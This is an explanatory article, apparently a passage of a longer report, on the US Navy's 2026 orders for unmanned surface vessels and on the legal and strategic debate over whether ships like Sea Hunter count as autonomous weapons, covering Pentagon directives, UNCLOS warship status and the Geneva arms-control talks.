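On May 29, the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven companies whose vessels would be tested at sea, and offered $15 million to each that completed the tests. Leidos was among them. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program*, the trials were to run from June to October. In July, two other companies sued over what they called their unfair exclusion, Ceder (2026) reported in *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV*.

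The trials tested how well each vessel could detect its surroundings, follow the collision rules and carry out a long mission. Saronic Technologies put its 180-foot Marauder through more than 140 scenarios, according to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). As with Sea Hunter's trials in 2017, nobody has published how often a person had to step in. It is also unclear whether any of the seven vessels has yet run for 720 hours.

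The Navy announced the result on September 29. Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic will each build 10 vessels at an average of $40 million apiece, with the first due by the end of September 2027, according to the Navy's announcement as carried in Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). Seapower Magazine's *HII Wins U.S. Navy Contract for 10 ROMULUS USVs* (2026) reports that Huntington Ingalls, the country's largest military shipbuilder, will supply a design called Romulus.

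The order comes to about $1.2 billion. The price per vessel, $40 million, is twice DARPA's old target, but inflation accounts for part of the difference and at least some of the new ships are much larger. The price probably doesn't include the missiles and sensors, since the Navy assigned payloads to separate programs in its budget papers for MASC.

Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines each received $15 million for finishing the trials, but none received a production order. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, wrote that the seventh company, Birdon, also finished the trials, though the Navy's announcement did not list it among the firms due a payment.

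The Navy has not publicly explained why Leidos lost. The company had the longest record with crewless ships of this size, so either that experience mattered less than price, payload and speed of production, or its rivals had caught up. Leidos may get another chance, because the Navy asked for a second round of proposals on September 23.

### Seahawk sails with a carrier

Seahawk, meanwhile, was preparing to deploy with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. It is the first crewless vessel too big to be carried on another ship to deploy with a carrier group. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao confirmed the deployment on October 14. The Maritime Executive reported that the carrier left San Diego on October 8, while Naval Today reported that it left in late September for the Middle East. Leidos had said on September 8 that Seahawk was operating with the group. Both reported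 departure dates are later, so Leidos must have been referring to training before the deployment.

Cao called the ship a force multiplier and asked his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it, and the Navy has not disclosed what the ship now carries. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organization RAND, told Breaking Defense before the deployment that the Navy was probably not ready to fire weapons from Seahawk, but would study how it might carry them.

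Bryan Clark, a former submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, expected Seahawk to do surveillance and perhaps electronic warfare. It can watch an area for longer than a helicopter, but it is slower than the carrier, so the group could leave it behind when moving fast. Clark also thought that crewless vessels might need fuel more often than the other escorts, which would mean more visits from vulnerable tankers. The crew of the destroyer USS Chafee had practiced refueling with Seahawk, using a hose trailed astern.

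The Navy has been testing ships like Sea Hunter since 2016, but in 2026 it was still deciding how to use them. In February, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, spoke of an "unmanned dilemma" about where such vessels belong in the fleet, and was not ready to publish a strategy. In May, a draft defense bill in the House would have made the Navy confirm that it had a plan for using crewless ships before it accepted any. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported that by late October the Navy's second-ranking officer was arguing for a more visible role for them.

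### Forecasts and deliveries

Trevithick (2026) wrote in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the Navy has "persistently struggled" with larger crewless fleets, and the record of its plans supports this.

| Plan | What the Navy intended | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| L3 contract, July 2020 | One medium prototype and up to eight more vessels | The Navy merged the program into MASC in 2025 |
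| Fiscal 2024 budget | Nine large vessels between fiscal 2025 and 2028 | The Navy merged the program into MASC without buying any |
| MASC, July 2025 | Prototypes within 18 months of an award | The Navy cancelled the competition in March 2026 |
| Officials' forecast, January 2026 | 11 medium vessels by 2027 and more than 30 by 2030 | 30 on order, with the first due by September 30, 2027 |

The forecast of 11 is hard to check because it depends on which ships count. Sea Hunter, Seahawk and the four Overlord vessels make six, and the Navy planned to take over a seventh prototype from DARPA in fiscal 2026. Builders would have to deliver four more ships by the end of 2027 if all seven count, or nine if only Sea Hunter and Seahawk do.

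The figure for 2030 is more believable than the earlier plans because the Navy has now signed production agreements. After the first deadline, the three companies would together have to deliver about nine ships a year, which is a reasonable pace for simple hulls if the engines pass the 30-day test.

Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander also predicted that crewless vessels would make up about 45 percent of the surface force by 2045. What that figure means depends on whether he was including small boats. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*, he said that the Navy had gone from four small crewless boats to nearly 400 during 2025. The Navy has fewer than 300 crewed warships and support ships, so if every small boat counted, crewless vessels would already make up more than 45 percent.

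## Is Sea Hunter a weapon, and why is it cited in debates about autonomous weapons?

Sea Hunter is not a weapon under US policy, because it is unarmed. Writers on autonomous weapons still cite it because an armed ship could use the same steering software, and because DARPA designed it to follow submarines that another ship or aircraft might then sink.

### Applying the definition

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Under the policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Engaging a target means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classifies certain guided missiles as semi-autonomous.

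Sea Hunter steers itself, and in DARPA's concept it could start trailing a submarine without a new order. But it is unarmed, so it could not attack the submarine. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not apply to unarmed platforms.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research reached a similar answer in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015). It noted that DARPA's phrase "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary" might worry people who took it to include attacks. It also pointed to the directive's rule that a person must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. That rule would matter if the Navy armed the ship.

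Some existing weapons fit the definition much better. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours, then find and destroy an enemy radar. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) for this example. In 1979, the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a moored device that fires a torpedo when it detects a submarine with the right acoustic signature. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the military ethicist George Lucas called CAPTOR "arguably already autonomous" and thought it had caused little protest partly because it stays in one place and threatens only submarines. It had also never killed a civilian.

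### What Robert Work promised

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, spoke at Sea Hunter's christening in 2016. "Imagine anti-submarine warfare wolfpacks," he said, using a term for the groups of German submarines that attacked convoys in the Second World War. He also imagined crewless flotillas for mine warfare, deception, electronic warfare and fighting other ships. At least some of those vessels would presumably carry weapons.

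Work also told reporters that there was no reason to be afraid of a ship like Sea Hunter. Even if the United States armed it one day, he said, humans would decide whether to use lethal force. Klare quotes Work's remark about wolfpacks but leaves out this assurance, so Work sounds more relaxed about machines that kill than he was.

But the assurance went further than the Pentagon's own rules. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop, but a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive still let officials waive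 some senior reviews and left key terms ambiguous.

The directive therefore allows later officials to approve a ship that chooses its own targets. Work was describing what he expected the Pentagon to do, and the directive does not require his successors to do it.

### From steering to shooting

Klare saw Sea Hunter as an early step toward swarms of crewless ships, "some capable of attacking submarines on their own". In 2016, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armed forces deploy them. Campaigners who want a ban that early have reason to worry about even unarmed forerunners, which suggest that the time to agree one is running out.

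The usual reply is that steering and attacking are separate functions under separate rules. Steering means keeping clear of other vessels, while attacking requires identifying an enemy, deciding that force is lawful, and firing. A navy can automate steering and leave attacks entirely to people.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Sea Hunter is secretly an autonomous weapon, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how the technology will be used. Sparrow and Lucas expected that if the project succeeded, its navigation and collision-avoidance abilities would spread to many other vessels. Five years later, the crewless ship Ranger fired a missile while running the same family of software. UNIDIR cited aerial drones as a precedent, since armed forces first used them for surveillance and began arming them within years.

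Crewless ships have already carried weapons, as Klare expected, but there is no public evidence that the US Navy has let one choose its own targets. The pressure to do so would come mostly from the risk of losing the radio link. If an enemy jams it, a ship that needs human permission cannot fire, and its commander must either accept that or let the software decide. Sparrow and Lucas thought it easier to keep a person involved on the surface than under water, where signals travel badly, but they doubted that human supervision would remain attractive against an enemy able to attack communications.

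### Nuclear-missile submarines

Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy all their weapons in a surprise attack. Klare asked whether a wolfpack trailing such a submarine might provoke its captain to launch the missiles before losing them. He also thought Russia or China could feel pressure to fire early if swarms of American drones seemed to threaten their ability to retaliate.

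Sea Hunter is poorly suited to hunting missile submarines. DARPA designed the program to track diesel-electric submarines, while Russia's and China's operational missile submarines run on nuclear power. Those submarines can sustain 20 knots or more for weeks, but Sea Hunter gets its 10,000-mile range at only 12 knots. They can also patrol near home, where their own navies could drive off an unarmed trimaran.

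But a submarine can carry nuclear weapons without being nuclear-powered. North Korea has built diesel-electric submarines to carry missiles, and in 2023 it unveiled one it called a "tactical nuclear attack submarine". A tracker that met DARPA's original requirements might well be able to follow that submarine.

Defenders of the program can also point out that following a submarine is not attacking it, but this would not reassure a government much. A missile submarine is safe because its enemies do not know where it is. Once a tracker is reporting its position, the submarine could be attacked at any time, and its crew would have no way to tell whether an attack was coming.

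The Cold War is some evidence against this worry. American submarines repeatedly followed Soviet missile submarines, once for about six weeks in 1978, and none of these trails led to a launch. But the Americans were trying to stay hidden. Sea Hunter was supposed to follow openly with active sonar, so the submarine's crew would know they were being followed and could tell their government. The government would then have time to protest or send ships to get in the way, but in a crisis the news could also add to the fear of an attack.

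The danger also depends on the number of trackers and submarines. One tracker can follow one submarine, so a country with several others hidden at sea can still retaliate. The danger is greatest for a country that keeps only one or two at sea. Klare's argument therefore applies much better to a large fleet of fast, cheap trackers than to Sea Hunter, and the vessels the Navy ordered in 2026 are not mainly trackers.

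### Seizure and misunderstanding

Other countries have already seized American crewless craft. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an underwater glider that a US survey ship was about to recover near the Philippines. China returned it five days later. In 2022, Iranian forces twice took small American sailing drones, first in the Persian Gulf and then in the Red Sea. Each time they released the drones within about a day, after US warships intervened.

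A crewless vessel is easier to seize because nobody aboard can resist. The absence of a crew may also make escalation less likely afterward. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Crewless ships might therefore cause more incidents, though each might be less likely to start a war.

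That reasoning depends on the other side understanding what the ship is doing. Sparrow and Lucas argued that a coastal state may find a crewless ship more suspicious than a crewed one, because its owner risks no lives by sending it somewhere dangerous. UNIDIR made a similar point and also warned of accidents. If an autonomous craft hit or attacked a foreign warship during a tense period, the other country might retaliate before anyone had established that it was a malfunction.

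One remedy is to agree on rules of behavior in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required a ship watching another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and not to endanger the other ship. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems.

Such an agreement could set a minimum distance for a crewless tracker and require its operators to answer the radio. A foreign navy could check whether both rules were followed by observing the ship, without seeing its code. The agreement would help less when the satellite link was down and nobody could answer. It would also be hard to apply to a submerged submarine, whose crew does not want to signal.

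### Is it easier to tell targets apart at sea?

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians. Klare thought a robot would struggle to recognize an armed pickup truck under a tarpaulin. He quoted Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, who argued that humans can understand unforeseen behavior because they can identify with other people. This objection is strongest in a crowded city. A submarine hunter, however, has to recognize a machine, and very few civilian submarines are as big as military ones or sound like them.

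For this reason, Sparrow and Lucas expected that if robots ever learn to make the distinction, they will be able to do it in war at sea. They still found four situations that would be hard for an armed autonomous vessel:

- It might meet a neutral country's warship that resembles an enemy's.
- An enemy ship might surrender using flags or lights.
- A ship might be too badly damaged to fight and unable to signal surrender.
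- A merchant ship might be carrying enemy troops, which is hard to establish without searching it.

The vessel could avoid some of these mistakes by attacking only ships that were already firing, but Sparrow and Lucas noted that this would make it much less useful.

Sea Hunter's own history is a reason for caution. In 2016 its engineers admitted that it could not tell a powered vessel from a sailboat, a much simpler task than recognizing a surrender. UNIDIR also questioned the common description of the sea as "uncluttered". Navies are likely to fight over the crowded parts, such as the Red Sea, even though most of the ocean is empty. A ship's acoustic signature can also change as its parts wear out or a shipyard refits it, so a stored library of signatures goes out of date.

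Attackers also have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sparrow thought machines would be unable to make this judgment for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thought they might eventually make it better than people. They agreed that it would be easier at sea because there are fewer civilians there, but that damage to the marine environment would be very hard to weigh.

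Sparrow and Lucas's most original argument concerns the legal requirement that attackers take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people. A crewless ship has nobody aboard to protect, so it might have to move closer, use active sonar or wait for a human to approve the attack. Taken to its limit, this argument would rule out fully autonomous attacks. Sparrow and Lucas also set out the reply that losing the ship could endanger friendly forces that depend on it. That reply seems right in the middle of a battle, but weaker when there is time to seek human approval.

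### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a country's armed forces and bears that country's external marks. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Sea Hunter belongs to the Navy and can carry the right marks, and an officer ashore could command it, so the dispute over whether it is a warship is mainly about the crew requirement.

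Sailors who supervise the ship remotely could count as its crew, since the definition does not say that a crew must be aboard. A stricter reading is that the drafters assumed a crew sails with its ship. The first reading is easier to defend when a team watches one ship continuously than when one person occasionally checks on a dozen.

In peacetime, Sea Hunter has a strong claim to immunity from other countries' authority on the high seas, even if it is not a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives complete immunity there to warships and to ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for noncommercial service. The United States has not ratified the convention but treats these rules as customary law, and it claimed immunity for the underwater glider that China took in 2016.

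Warship status matters more in war, because by tradition only warships may carry out attacks at sea. If an armed crewless ship did not qualify, its attacks might be unlawful. One possible solution is to treat the crewless ship as part of the crewed ship that controls it. Sparrow and Lucas thought this plausible for remotely piloted craft, but they thought a craft capable of long autonomous operation should count as a vessel in its own right. As a ship becomes more autonomous, it has a greater need for its own legal status, but it also becomes harder to say who its crew is.

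Lawyers could instead treat the whole ship as a weapon, like a very slow torpedo. The officer who sent it out would then be responsible for how it was used. Sparrow and Lucas wrote that if an enemy ship surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. Treating a crewless ship as a weapon could therefore remove the requirement that it detect a surrender, which is hard to accept for a ship that might be at sea for weeks before it attacks.

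Vessels also have a duty to help people in the water when they can do so safely. Sea Hunter has no living quarters, but Sparrow and Lucas suggested that armed crewless ships could carry life rafts or locator beacons to drop. They also thought the duty might be stronger for a crewless ship, if it has the equipment, because a rescue would put no crew at risk. Nobody expects a cruise missile to carry a life raft, but it is more reasonable to expect one on a 132-foot ship such as Sea Hunter.

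### US policy and the Geneva talks in December 2026

In a June 5 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a deadline of 90 days, which would have been early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished.

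In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law and require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Oliverio (2026) reported on September 30 in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. In December, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to organize the command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

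The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They agreed instead to work on an "instrument" that could be voluntary, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Decisions require consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that wanted binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
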